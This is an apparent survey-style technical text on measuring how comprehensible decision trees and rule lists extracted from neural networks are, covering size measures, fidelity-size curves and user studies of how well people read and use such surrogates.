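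Trained networks can also have far fewer regions than the limit allows. For 20 problems, *Towards Interpretable ANNs* converted networks with ten hidden units, which can have at most 1,024 patterns. The average number of rules ranged from about 10, for diagnosing thyroid disease, to 282, for a simulated dog driving sheep. Some of the reduction came from deleting rules whose conditions contradicted each other. The trees were then pruned by the same procedure as ordinary trees, so the counts may understate the size of a tree that matches the network on every possible input.

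The sheep-driving problem shows how much the choice of measure matters for such trees. The table compares the exact trees with trees that C5, a successor to C4.5, learned from the network's outputs using single-feature tests. Extended C-Net, a hybrid method, fits a C5 tree to the values of the last hidden layer and translates its tests back into weighted sums of the inputs. The last two columns are estimates from the averages, and the last column assumes every weighted sum uses all four inputs.

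| Method | Fidelity | Rules | Conditions per rule | All conditions | All symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C5 | 92.7% | 1,098 | 5.3 | 5,800 | 5,800 |
| Extended C-Net | 98.3% | 347 | 4.1 | 1,400 | 5,600 |
| Exact tree | 100% | 282 | 9.0 | 2,500 | 10,200 |

The exact tree has the fewest rules, ranks in the middle on total conditions, and has the most conditions per rule and the most symbols. No one is likely to read any of these surrogates from beginning to end.

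*NN2Rules* avoids weighted sums by requiring categorical features, but this makes its lists longer, as with the 12,802 rules for the income data. The lists are long partly because the method considers features in a fixed order, and a rule can use a feature only if it also specifies all the earlier ones. The first five income features have three values each, so a rule that depends only on the sixth feature has to appear 3⁵ = 243 times. The paper acknowledges that this breaks broad rules into many narrow ones.

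Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, extend exact conversion to convolutional and recurrent networks and to other activation functions made of straight pieces. Curved activation functions must be approximated with such pieces, and the number of patterns grows quickly with the number of pieces. Ten units have up to 1,024 patterns with two pieces each and up to 59,049 with three. Monke and colleagues concede that their trees may be too complex to understand, and they use them to calculate how much each feature contributes to the output. They also expect difficulties with larger networks, such as those for images.

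A tree that is too large for a person to read can still be useful for automated verification. Chang and colleagues used their trees to verify controllers for two standard control problems. Verification was up to 21 times faster than with the original network on one problem and twice as fast on the other.

### Plotting fidelity against size

A single pair of figures, such as Trepan's 94.1% fidelity with 11.8 nodes on the heart data, doesn't show how faithful a smaller or larger tree would be. Three nodes might already give 93%, in which case most of the tree is unnecessary, or 30 nodes might give 99%, in which case the size limit keeps the tree from capturing part of the network's behaviour. We therefore extract surrogates of several sizes from one network and plot their fidelity on held-out inputs against one size measure. Trepan grows its tree best-first, so a single run provides these surrogates.

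For the two-input network, we can extend B by adding single-feature tests inside the triangle where it is wrong. Splitting its "no" leaf at x1 = 0.6 and then at x2 = 0.6 corrects half the triangle's area. Repeating this on the smaller triangles that remain gives the last two rows:

| Surrogate | Leaves | Fidelity on the diagonal | Fidelity on the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always no | 1 | 60% | 47% |
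| A | 2 | 100% | 76% |
| B | 3 | 90% | 98% |
| B, extended once | 5 | 100% | 99% |
| B, extended twice | 9 | 100% | 99.5% |
| B, extended three times | 17 | 100% | 99.75% |

The left end of a fidelity-size curve is the fidelity of a constant output, so only the rise above it is due to the surrogate. The steep part covers the sizes at which extra tests are worth reading. On the square, this part ends at three leaves, after which halving the disagreement requires roughly doubling the tree. On the diagonal, two leaves are enough, and further tests add no fidelity. The curve therefore needs a stated evaluation distribution, like any other fidelity figure.

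A long, slow climb at the right end can also mean that the surrogate uses the wrong kind of test. The extended versions of B never reach 100% on the square, but adding the single test x1 + x2 > 1.2 to B's "no" leaf instead makes the tree exact with four leaves.

*NN2Rules* plots such curves for its four data sets, adding the rules that apply to the most training records first. It treats a steeper curve as better. With 20% of the rules, fidelity is highest on the income data, followed by contraception, nursery and cars. But the horizontal axis shows the percentage of the full list, and 20% is about 2,560 rules for income and 36 for cars. The number of rules would be a better axis, because a reader has to read each rule. The supported rules for nursery come within a point of the fidelity of those for income, with fewer than half as many rules.

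All the points on a curve should also come from the same network. Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019), in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, report trees for the income data with average path lengths of 1.7, 16 and 39 and fidelities of 100%, 98% and 95%. Each tree describes a different network, and the networks with the shortest trees were regularised most strongly to be simple. The figures therefore show that simple networks are easier to summarise. They do not show that a larger tree describes a given network less faithfully, although plotting them on one curve would suggest it.

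### Where small and comprehensible come apart

The four-leaf tree just described and the seven-leaf surrogate C compute the same function, so the difference in size has nothing to do with the network. The order of the tests can also change a tree's size. Suppose a tree should output yes if a and b are true, or if a is false and c is true. It needs four leaves if it tests a first, but six if it tests b first.

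*Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) removes this dependence on order by converting each tree into a minimal formula, a shortest list of "and" rules joined by "or". Two trees are equivalent exactly when their minimal formulas match. In *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, Marques-Silva (2025) notes that equivalent trees can make up a significant fraction of the near-optimal trees for a data set, and shows that they can be compared without the minimal formula.

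The minimal formula can leave out a useful rule. In the example above, it has two rules, "a and b" and "not a and c". It omits "b and c", which also always gives yes, because the other two rules already cover every such case. But "b and c" would help someone who doesn't know a. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* contrasts the minimal formula with a longer standard form that includes rules of this kind.

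A rule can be short but hard to understand if its features mean little to the reader. *NN2Rules* allows numerical features to be sorted into hash buckets, which group values by an arbitrary calculation. The rule "Yes if the postcode is in bucket 7" has only one condition, but a reader learns almost nothing from it. Extended C-Net has a similar problem before it translates its tests back to the inputs. A condition such as "hidden unit 3 exceeds 0.8" is short, but it is only as understandable as hidden unit 3. Translation replaces the unit's name with a weighted sum of the inputs and adds conditions on which earlier units are on.

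A large tree can have shorter paths than a small one. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves would take many pages to print, yet each input passes through only ten tests. A tree with 21 leaves in a single chain is far smaller, but some inputs pass through 20 tests. The larger tree is easier to use for finding out why one patient was classified as diseased, but the smaller one gives a reader an easier overview of the network.

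This could even reverse the protein-coding result. If both trees were balanced, with inputs splitting evenly at each test, an input would go through about seven one-symbol tests in C4.5's 155-node tree. In Trepan's ten-node tree, it would go through between three and four tests averaging 3.6 symbols each, or about 12 symbols in total. Craven and Shavlik do not report path lengths, so the actual figures may differ.

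### Freitas's objections and the case for counting

Freitas (2014) argues in *Comprehensible Classification Models* against using size as the only criterion of comprehensibility. He objects that size is purely syntactic and takes no account of what the features mean to the reader, as with the postcode buckets. He also objects that a model can be too simple. Specialists may distrust a model that reduces a problem they know to be complicated to one or two conditions. In some tests with people, larger models did better than smaller ones.

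Schaaf and colleagues found an example of an oversimplified tree when they extracted two trees from networks that classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous. The first had an average path length of 1 and tested only whether the mushroom had no odour. The second had an average path length of 6.1 and showed which combinations of features led to each class. They judged the second tree more useful, because the single test in the first supports hardly any conclusions about the network as a whole. However, this was their own judgement, and the two trees came from differently trained networks.

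The objection about oversimplification is strongest when a tree is small because it omits part of the network's behaviour, which fidelity and the fidelity-size curve can reveal. If a network depends only on odour, a one-test tree is the right description of it, even if a mushroom expert finds it disappointing. The objection about meaning is harder to answer because the count of nodes or symbols is the same whether a tree tests odour or an arbitrary bucket.

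The reasons for using size as a measure are mainly practical. Counting is fast enough that researchers can compare thousands of trees, and anyone who counts the same tree by the same definition gets the same number. Algorithms can also optimise size directly. For example, Trepan stops at a node limit, and MUSE subtracts the number of conditions from its score.

Tree size can also influence how the network is trained. Tree regularisation penalises a network during training if the tree extracted from it has a long average path. Path length does not change smoothly with the network's weights, so the method needs a second network to estimate it. In a later method, Schaaf and colleagues instead push most weights towards zero and discourage units in the same layer from having similar weights. The network's decision boundaries then tend to run along the input axes, so small trees can follow them.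 On the three data sets where they could compare the two methods, theirs was roughly 30 to 70 times faster. On hospital readmissions, it raised the fidelity of the extracted trees from 81% to 92%, but those trees described a different network from the one that training without the penalty would have produced.

Optimising a count is risky if the algorithm can lower it without making the surrogate easier to read. Minimising nodes favours tests on weighted sums, minimising conditions favours features that summarise many others, and minimising average path length favours trees with short paths for common inputs and very long paths for rare ones. Comparing only surrogates that use the same features and the same kinds of test prevents the first two problems. Schaaf and colleagues, who measured complexity by path length throughout, suggest user studies as the next step.

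## Experiments on whether people can read rules and trees

User studies of the kind Schaaf and colleagues call for exist for trees and rules in general, and a few cover trees extracted from networks. Participants answer questions only about the tree or rule set they are shown, so they can get every answer right even if the surrogate approximates its network poorly. Testing whether people can predict the network's own outputs requires separate experiments.

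### Tasks and measures

Most studies use some of the following tasks. The examples refer to surrogate B, which outputs yes if x1 or x2 exceeds 0.7.

- **Classify:** find the output for a given input. At x1 = 0.65 and x2 = 0.8, B outputs yes.
- **Explain:** say which values would have to change to give a different output, which would have to stay the same, and which are irrelevant. For the same input, x2 would have to fall to 0.7 or below while x1 stayed where it is.
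- **Validate:** decide whether the tree agrees with a general statement. "The output is yes whenever x2 exceeds 0.7" is true of B.
- **Discover:** find something unusual in the tree. For example, most birds may end at one leaf and a few at another because they cannot fly.
- **Compare:** either decide whether two models always give the same output, or say which of them is easier to understand. Only the first version has a right answer.

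Researchers record how many answers are correct and how long each one takes, which shows how well people can use a surrogate. To learn what participants think of the surrogate, researchers also ask them how confident they are and how difficult they found the question or the tree.

Response time means little without accuracy, because people can guess quickly. Accuracy also depends on the number of answer options. If people guess at random when they don't know the answer, a score of 90% means that they knew the answer to 80% of the questions if these were yes-or-no, and 88% if each had seven options.

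### Decision tables against trees and rules

One early experiment held the task constant and varied the format. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, compared decision tables, binary trees, ordinary rules, and oblique rules, whose conditions use weighted sums of several features. A decision table lists combinations of conditions with their outputs, and each input matches exactly one row. Surrogate B looks like this as a table:

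| x1 above 0.7? | x2 above 0.7? | Output |
|---|---|---|
| yes | either | yes |
| no | yes | yes |
| no | no | no |

The three rows correspond to B's three leaves, so the table and the tree contain the same rules and differ only in layout.

Participants classified cases, checked statements against a model, and decided whether two models were equivalent. They did significantly better with decision tables on all three measures (accuracy, time and confidence). In a vote afterwards, they also clearly preferred the tables for ease of use.

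*What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) points out that all the participants were business students with no experience of any of the formats, and that the models had only two classes. The results may therefore show which format beginners learn fastest. A table also needs a column for every feature it uses, so its advantage may not extend to surrogates that use many features.

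The same experiment gives some support for using size as a measure of comprehensibility. According to Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, larger models led to more wrong answers, longer answer times and lower confidence, although the effect was weaker in parts of the study. They add that the published study includes no information on whether the students knew anything about the subject of the data.

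### Question depth

Piltaver and colleagues studied only trees, but varied their structure systematically. Their 69 respondents came from a Slovenian research institute and a Croatian university. Of these, 52 (26 students, 19 data-mining experts and 7 other computing specialists) answered all 98 questions, and the other 17 answered only the classification questions. Every tree had 3 to 11 leaves and sorted animals into classes such as birds and reptiles, using features such as feathers and number of legs. Respondents received the questions within each task in different orders, so practice did not make particular trees seem easier.

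| Task | Questions | Correct answers | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 30 | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
| Explain | 18 | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
| Validate | 23 | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
| Discover | 8 | 72.8% | 25.9 s |

The remaining 19 questions asked for opinions. Almost everyone could follow a single path correctly, but more than a quarter of the answers were wrong when people had to find something new in a tree. Experience mattered most on these discovery questions, where experts gave 89% correct answers and students 64%. On the explanation questions, experts gave 96% correct answers and students 83%, while on the validation questions the two groups did equally well. A study that tests only students may therefore underestimate how much experienced readers can learn from a tree.

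Most of the questions varied one of three properties while keeping the other two fixed: the number of leaves, the branching factor (the number of outcomes per test), and the question depth. Question depth is the depth of the deepest leaf a reader must reach to answer, so it can differ between questions about the same tree. In surrogate B, for example, it is 1 for classifying an input with x1 = 0.8 and 2 for classifying one with x1 = 0.3.

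Question depth had the strongest effect of the three. On the classification questions, greater depth significantly increased answer time in 13 of 18 comparisons and rated difficulty in 16 of 18. It did not affect the share of correct answers, which was close to 100%. In the other tasks, people answered fewer of the deeper questions correctly, but the differences were not statistically significant.

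More leaves also made questions harder and slower to answer, mainly for nontrivial questions, though the statistical evidence was generally weaker than for question depth. The effects of leaf count and question depth were closer in the validation and discovery tasks. Those tasks require readers to look at more of the tree, whereas a reader who needs only one path can ignore the other leaves.

Part of the result on time is an artefact. To answer an explanation question, respondents had to click once per level of depth, so deeper questions would have taken longer even if they were no harder to understand. Classification questions are better evidence because they needed only one click at any depth.

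The choice of animals as the subject may also have weakened the effects of tree structure. Piltaver and colleagues chose a familiar subject so that differences in knowledge would not distort the results. But anyone who reads that an animal has feathers can tell that it is a bird without using the tree, which is not possible for readers of a tree about loan decisions.

The unsurprising result that longer paths take longer to follow helps in choosing a size measure. When readers classify cases drawn from the data, the average question depth equals the average path length, so this measure should predict their effort better than the number of leaves. The number of leaves matters more when readers check general statements, because they may have to visit most of the tree.

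### Weighted depth as a predictor of ratings

Piltaver and colleagues turned this idea into two measures for a whole tree. Each leaf l has a depth d(l) and a weight w(l), which can reflect how common or important its cases are:

c1 = Σ w(l) × d(l)

c2 = Σ w(l) × (sum of the branching factors on the path from the root to l)

Both sums run over all the leaves. With every weight set to 1, c1 for surrogate B is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, because its leaves have depths 1, 2 and 2, and c2 is 2 + 4 + 4 = 10, because each test has two outcomes. If we instead weight each leaf by its share of the data, c1 becomes the average path length.

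| Surrogate | c1 | c2 | c1 weighted by data | c2 weighted by data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 10 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| C | 20 | 40 | 2.5 | 5 |

To test the measures, the 52 respondents who finished the survey rated 11 trees on a five-level scale from very easy to very difficult to comprehend. The table shows how closely each measure correlated with the average ratings, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship:

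| Measure | Correlation with average rating |
|---|---|
| Number of leaves | 0.97 |
| c2, weighted by data | 0.94 |
| c2 | 0.90 |
| Number of nodes, including leaves | 0.88 |
| c1 | 0.74 |
| Maximum depth | 0.57 |
| Branching factor | 0.17 |

The number of leaves, the simplest measure, did best, so the ratings give no reason to prefer the new measures. This doesn't contradict the result on question depth, because respondents rated whole trees and had no particular question to answer. With only 11 trees, the order near the top is uncertain. A rough 95% interval runs from 0.89 to 0.99 for the number of leaves and from 0.65 to 0.97 for unweighted c2.

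For most surrogates, c2 gives no more information than c1. If every test has two outcomes, as in surrogates A, B and C, c2 is exactly twice c1, so both have the same correlation with any set of ratings. The difference between 0.74 and 0.90 comes from the survey's trees with three or four outcomes per test.

Piltaver and colleagues judge c1 and c2 against people's ratings, so a high correlation shows only that a measure predicts opinion. A fairer test would compare the measures with the time people need to answer a realistic mix of questions. All 11 trees were also small, and none had an average rating as bad as "difficult to comprehend", so the correlations cannot show whether a tree with 100 leaves is harder to understand than one with 50.

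### Display, names and new concepts

A tree's leaf count and depth don't depend on how it is drawn. Respondents in the same survey saw pairs of trees side by side and rated the difference in comprehensibility from −3 to 3, where 3 meant one was much more comprehensible than the other. Orange and Weka, in the table below, are data-mining programs that draw trees as diagrams.

| Comparison | Average rating |
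|---|---|
| Orange diagram over plain text | 2.31 |
| 4 leaves over 10 leaves | 1.92 |
| Meaningful names over arbitrary names | 1.54 |
| Orange diagram over Weka diagram | 1.1 |
| Orderly layout over random layout | 0.56 |

Replacing plain text with a diagram improved the ratings more than cutting the tree from ten leaves to four. Piltaver and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have been biased towards Orange diagrams because they had used them throughout the survey. Even so, papers that print extracted rules as plain text may make them look harder to read than they are.

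The result for names supports Freitas's objection that measures of size leave out what the features mean. Respondents also took longer and made more mistakes when checking negated statements than positive ones, and this effect was larger than that of adding depth, leaves or branches. Piltaver and colleagues conclude that trees and rules should avoid negations too. This is plausible, but the experiment tested negations only in the questions, not in conditions such as "not x5" in Craven's example.

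Defining new concepts can also shorten a text. If we define "high" as "x1 exceeds 0.7 or x2 exceeds 0.7", surrogate B shrinks to the rule "yes if high", but the reader has to look up or remember the definition. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied the length of rule sets, the number of newly defined concepts and the repetition of terms. Participants worked out an output, checked a suggested output, or decided whether a change to the input would affect the suggestion's correctness. New concepts affected performance more than repeated terms did in all three tasks and both subject areas. A count of conditions would not reflect this difference, because it falls when a definition replaces several conditions and rises when a condition is repeated.

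### Trepan with an ontology

In *TREPAN Reloaded* (2019), Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues tested whether choosing more familiar features makes extracted trees easier to use. Their version of Trepan uses an ontology, a formal description of a subject that records which concepts are special cases of others. For example, "male" is a special case of "gender", which is a special case of "quality". They assume that people find general concepts easier than specific ones, so their algorithm favours tests on general concepts.

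It first gives each feature X a score for how specific it is:

IC(X) = 1 − log(number of concepts under X) / log(number of concepts in the ontology).

It then takes the usual measure of how well a test on X separates the classes and multiplies it by 1 − IC(X). The paper's illustration uses an ontology of 13 concepts. "Loan applicant" has two concepts under it, counting itself and an empty concept, so its IC is 0.73 and the algorithm multiplies the value of a test on it by 0.27. The most general concept, "entity", has 12 under it, and its multiplier is 0.97. A feature missing from the ontology gets a value of zero, so the tree has no reason to test it, and readers may not learn that the network depends on it.

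Confalonieri and colleagues also define a score for the syntactic complexity of a tree, based on the results of Piltaver and colleagues:

U = α × n/5 + (1 − α) × b/25.

Here n is the number of leaves, b is the number of branches on the paths from the root to all the leaves, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. If we calculate b as in unweighted c2 and set α to 0.5, surrogate A scores 0.28, B scores 0.5 and C scores 1.5.

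For the user study, Confalonieri and colleagues trained one network on loan applications and another on heart-disease records. From each network they extracted a small, a medium and a large tree with the ontology, and three more of the same sizes without it. The small trees had up to 10 internal nodes and the large ones 21 to 30. The 63 participants were friends and acquaintances of the researchers; 28 had a doctorate and 47 had some familiarity with decision trees. Each participant used the six trees for either loans or heart disease. They classified cases with the trees and also decided whether statements about a tree were true, a task the researchers call inspection.

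| Task and measure | Trepan | Trepan with ontology |
|---|---|---|
| Classification: correct | 87% | 94% |
| Classification: mean time | 43.3 s | 24.3 s |
| Classification: confidence (1–5) | 4.38 | 4.56 |
| Classification: rated ease (1–5) | 4.06 | 4.50 |
| Inspection: correct | 78% | 90% |
| Inspection: mean time | 35.9 s | 26.6 s |
| Inspection: confidence (1–5) | 4.10 | 4.36 |
| Inspection: rated ease (1–5) | 3.83 | 4.20 |

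The ontology roughly halved the number of wrong answers in both tasks. All the differences were statistically significant. The mean times are less reliable than the other figures because a few very slow answers can dominate them. For classification without the ontology, the standard deviation was 61 seconds, larger than the mean. Confalonieri and colleagues therefore analysed the logarithm of the time for correct answers, and the ontology's advantage remained.

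People also gave fewer correct answers and took longer when a tree's syntactic complexity score was higher. This supports the score better than its link to ratings does, because it concerns what people could do with the trees. But complexity does not explain why the ontology helped. The ontology lowered the average score only from 2.89 to 2.63 for loans and from 3.56 to 3.46 for heart disease, and its effect on correct answers remained when the analysis controlled for complexity. The choice of features probably accounts for most of the benefit.

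The study compares only six pairs of trees, which is a weakness. The analysis allows for differences between participants, but not for the chance that one tree was unusually clear or its questions unusually easy. Extracting more trees from more networks would solve this problem, but recruiting more participants would not.

### The price in fidelity

Fidelity fell from 92.73% to 92.63% for loans and from 89.23% to 88.17% for heart disease. Confalonieri and colleagues describe the loss as about one percent on both data sets, but for loans it was only 0.1 percentage points. They argue that such a small loss is worth accepting for a tree that people understand much better.

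The heart-disease figures cannot all come from the same test examples. The network's accuracy is 94.65%, and the trees' average accuracy is 82.43% without the ontology and 80.87% with it. On the same examples, fidelity could be at most 87.78% without the ontology and 86.22% with it, but both reported fidelities are higher. The loss of about one point is therefore uncertain, although the loan figures are consistent with each other.

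For loans, the ontology reduced the trees' accuracy from 86.03% to 82.80%, a larger effect than it had on fidelity. Because there are only two classes, we can calculate how often each model was wrong when the tree and the network disagreed. Without the ontology, only the tree was wrong on 3.6% of applications and only the network on 3.7%. With it, these shares were 5.3% and 2.1%, so total disagreement hardly changed. Adding the ontology therefore loses almost no fidelity for people who want to understand the network, but those who plan to use the tree in its place lose about three percentage points of accuracy.

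In a longer version of the work, *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations* (2021), Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues report a user study with four tasks and also compare participants' free-text answers. The trees made with the ontology were again significantly easier to understand, with little loss of fidelity.

### What people find plausible

Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish between comprehensibility and plausibility, which other studies often combine under one name. They define a model as more comprehensible if people make fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases, and as more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. Their experiments measure only plausibility.

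Fürnkranz and colleagues showed pairs of rules to workers on a crowdsourcing website who lived in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. The two rules in a pair covered a similar number of examples, and usually one was short and the other long. The rules concerned poisonous mushrooms, traffic accidents by country, quality of living in cities, and film ratings. The researchers chose these subjects so that people would understand the rules but could not reliably tell whether they were true. Workers stated a strong preference, a weak preference or no preference, and received seven cents per judgement.

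390 people made 2,958 judgements in five experiments, but only 1,002 of these judgements come from the main comparison of short and long rules. Participants did not prefer shorter rules in any of the four subjects. They found longer rules more plausible for mushrooms and cities, while length made no significant difference for traffic and films.

One possible explanation is that people misunderstand "and". In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants read a description of a woman named Linda, and 85% thought it more probable that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller. This cannot be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Adding a condition to a rule can likewise make it sound more convincing, although it cannot make the rule cover more cases.

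Fürnkranz and colleagues checked this by repeating the comparison with workers who had to pass test questions on the meaning of "and". The preference for longer rules stopped being significant for cities but persisted for mushrooms, with a rank correlation of 0.28 between length and preference (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The mushroom results come from only ten pairs of rules, so a few unusual pairs could have produced much of the correlation.

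When workers saw how many film examples each rule got right and wrong, they preferred rules with a higher share of right answers but ignored how many examples supported each rule, a bias psychologists call insensitivity to sample size. A reader with this bias would trust a rule with perfect precision on ten inputs as much as one with perfect precision on ten thousand. Workers also tended to favour rules with conditions that other people had rated as relevant to the subject, and a single relevant condition could be enough.

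Someone who wants to know what a class is like may reasonably prefer a longer rule. "An animal with a trunk is an elephant" is enough to recognise an elephant, but it omits the tusks, the thick skin and the size. Fürnkranz and colleagues call such a short rule discriminative, and call a rule characteristic if it lists the properties that members of a class share. This could explain why Schaaf and colleagues were dissatisfied with a tree that classified mushrooms by odour alone.

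For a reader who wants to understand a network, however, extra conditions can mislead. Compare two rules for the two-input network:

- yes if x1 exceeds 0.7
- yes if x1 exceeds 0.7 and x2 exceeds 0.7

On the diagonal, both rules cover the same inputs, and each has a fidelity of 90% if the default output is "no". A reader may find the second rule more convincing because it includes more evidence. But the network outputs "yes" if either input exceeds 0.7, so the second condition is unnecessary. On the whole square, the first rule has a fidelity of 77% and the second 56%.

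### Preference against performance

People sometimes prefer the representations they use best. In the study by Huysmans and colleagues, students preferred decision tables and also did best with them. In the first study by Confalonieri and colleagues, people gave more correct answers in less time with the trees they rated as easier.

Ratings are most reliable when people rate a question they have just answered. In the survey by Piltaver and colleagues, the average difficulty rating of a question correlated highly with the time people took to answer it. Judgements about a whole tree, or about which of two trees is better, are less informative.

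Opinions on tree depth, for example, did not reveal how depth affected individual questions. Respondents compared two trees with nine leaves and three outcomes per test. One had a maximum depth of 2, so every leaf was two tests from the root. The other had a maximum depth of 4, so its leaves were between one and four tests from the root, with an average of 2.7. Only 29% of respondents saw more than a slight difference in comprehensibility, and they were about evenly divided over which tree was better. Yet question depth affected time more than anything else about the trees. Respondents could reasonably see little overall difference between the two trees, because the deeper one makes some questions easier and others harder.

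Respondents also disagreed about the number of outcomes per test. About 42% saw little or no difference between a tree with three outcomes per test and its binary version, and the rest were evenly split over which they preferred. In the timed tasks, people took longer to answer non-trivial questions of the same depth when tests had more outcomes. But three-way tests also shorten the paths, so this result doesn't show which whole tree people would use faster.

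Knowledge of the subject can make people prefer larger models. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a survey in which students found larger models easier to understand for data on labour agreements, which they were expected to know about, but found smaller models easier for data on contact lenses. In another study they cite, doctors rejected rules from a decision tree as too short and preferred explanations that listed a weight for every feature. Neither result shows that people made fewer mistakes with the larger models. A doctor may reject a short rule because it omits something important or because it doesn't look like a medical explanation.

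Confidence ratings are also a poor substitute for correct answers. On the inspection questions about ordinary Trepan trees, participants were wrong 22% of the time, but their average confidence was 4.10 out of 5. If participants guessed between true and false whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it only 56% of the time. With the ontology, this estimate rises to 80%, while average confidence rises by only a quarter of a point.

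## Whether reading the surrogate gives understanding of the network

Even someone who reads surrogate A correctly will expect the network to output yes at x1 = 0.65 and x2 = 0.3, where it outputs no.

Ribeiro and colleagues object to surrogates for whole models. They argue that a simple tree cannot capture everything a complex model does, and that its readers may draw wrong conclusions because they cannot tell where it is faithful. To find out how often this happens, researchers have to score people's answers about the network against what the network does.

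### Four tests of understanding the network

- **Forward simulation:** predict the network's output on a new input.
- **Counterfactual simulation:** after seeing an input and the network's output for it, predict the output when the input changes. Surrogate A misleads its readers when only x2 changes, because it ignores x2.
- **Error detection:** recognise an input on which the network's output is wrong.
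- **Decision-making:** make a decision of one's own with the network's output and an explanation at hand.

The first two tests measure simulatability, which *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines as how well someone can predict a model's outputs when given its explanations. The other two also require knowledge of the subject, because a reader needs some idea of the right diagnosis to recognise a wrong one. A surrogate can also fail to show the errors that readers are looking for. The shortened rule lists in *NN2Rules* left out about half of the network's errors on two data sets.

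### Controls

People can often predict a network without understanding it. If the network is usually right, participants who guess the true answer from common sense will match it on most inputs, whatever explanation they see. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, built four controls into their simulation tests:

- They tested people on different inputs from the ones they explained, because an explanation often reveals the output for its own input.
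- They measured accuracy before and after people saw explanations. Participants were already right on 63% of film reviews and 71% of income records before seeing any, when guessing would give 50%.
- They used equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs for each class, so that someone who always named the true class would score 50%.
- They required an answer for every input. Otherwise, an explanation that applies to very few inputs can look good because people answer only the easy questions.

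The third control makes the test unlike normal use. The two networks in the study were wrong on half the test inputs, but on only 17% and 19% of ordinary inputs.

Experiments on surrogates should also include, as a control, inputs on which the surrogate and the network disagree. If fidelity is 95%, a test of 20 random inputs contains one such input on average, so a high score mainly shows that people can read the surrogate. These inputs are easy to collect because finding them requires no true labels. With two classes, anyone who follows the surrogate correctly gets all of them wrong. People who do well on them must have learned something about the network that the surrogate omits, perhaps by studying examples of the network's outputs. None of the experiments below deliberately included such inputs.

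### From reading the surrogate to predicting the network

Suppose a reader applies the surrogate correctly with probability r, and the surrogate's fidelity is F. With two classes, the reader can predict the network correctly in two ways: by applying the surrogate correctly where it agrees with the network, or by misapplying it where it disagrees. If the reader's mistakes are independent of the surrogate's disagreements, the probability of a correct prediction is

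P = rF + (1 − r)(1 − F).

| | r | F | Reader and surrogate both right | Both wrong | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small tree | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.8075 | 0.0075 | 0.815 |
| Large tree | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.735 | 0.005 | 0.74 |

The large tree's fidelity is 13 points higher, but people predict the network better after reading the small tree. To do equally well with the large tree, they would have to apply it correctly 83% of the time.

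We can also write the formula as P − ½ = 2(r − ½)(F − ½). An extra point of fidelity therefore raises P by 2r − 1 points, which is 0.9 for the small tree and 0.5 for the large one. The best tree for a reader may be much smaller than the size at which fidelity levels off.

The formula can be applied to the trees that Confalonieri and colleagues extracted with and without an ontology. For the loan data, combining people's classification scores with the trees' fidelities gives a P of 82% without the ontology and 88% with it. For heart disease, P rises from 79% to 84%, even though fidelity falls by one percentage point. These values are estimates, because the participants answered questions about the trees, not the networks, and their classification scores are averages over both domains.

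Like fidelity, P needs a baseline. If the network outputs "no" on 80% of inputs, someone who always answers "no" does nearly as well as the small tree's readers.

### Where independence fails

Let s be the share of inputs on which the reader misapplies the surrogate and the surrogate also disagrees with the network. Then, without any assumption about independence,

P = r + F − 1 + 2s.

In both examples, s can be anything from zero to the smaller of 1 − r and 1 − F. P is therefore between 0.80 and 0.90 for the small tree and between 0.73 and 0.77 for the large one, so it is higher for the small tree whatever values s takes.

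Readers' errors probably depend somewhat on the surrogate's, because the same inputs can be hard for both. Surrogate B's errors on the diagonal make up a tenth of the data, and all of them are on inputs that need two tests. Suppose a reader makes mistakes on 10% of inputs that need two tests and on none that need one. Then r is 0.93, s is 0.01 and P is 0.85, compared with 0.844 if the errors were independent.

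Background knowledge is a more serious problem. Readers who know the subject may override the tree when its output looks wrong to them. This improves their predictions of the network's output when the network was right and the tree departed from it, but worsens them when the tree copied one of the network's errors, because readers then predict what the network should output rather than what it does. The formula is therefore least reliable for the inputs that matter most in detecting errors.

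With more than two classes, a reader's mistake and a surrogate's mistake need not cancel out. If there are k classes and all wrong answers are equally likely, the second term of the formula shrinks to (1 − r)(1 − F)/(k − 1).

### Trees extracted from other complex models

The user study in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* used trees extracted from two models, neither of which was a neural network. One was a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) that predicted diabetes risk from 384 features, and the other was a controller that balanced a pole on a moving cart. The participants were 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning.

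For the diabetes model, each student answered five questions about a tree with 31 nodes and five about a rule list. They were more accurate with the tree (p = 0.02), although it was much larger. One question required them to see that only the first three lines of the rule list mattered for patients taking arthritis medication, and 65% answered it correctly, compared with 91% for the equivalent question about the tree. For the controller, the difference between a 15-node tree and a rule set was not statistically significant.

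These results concern r, since the questions were about the surrogates. But the study also checked whether the surrogates' answers were true of the original model. For a question like whether patients over a certain age are at high risk, the right answer was the forest's most common output for such patients. For a question about the effect of giving up smoking, it was the change in the forest's average output when that feature changed. The tree gave the right answer to all four diabetes questions that the researchers could check this way, and the rule list to three. For the controller, both surrogates were right every time.

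Checking general statements is useful because people read a tree to learn them as well as to classify single cases. But four questions are very few. Even if they were a random sample, a perfect score would be compatible with the tree being wrong on up to 53% of all possible questions.

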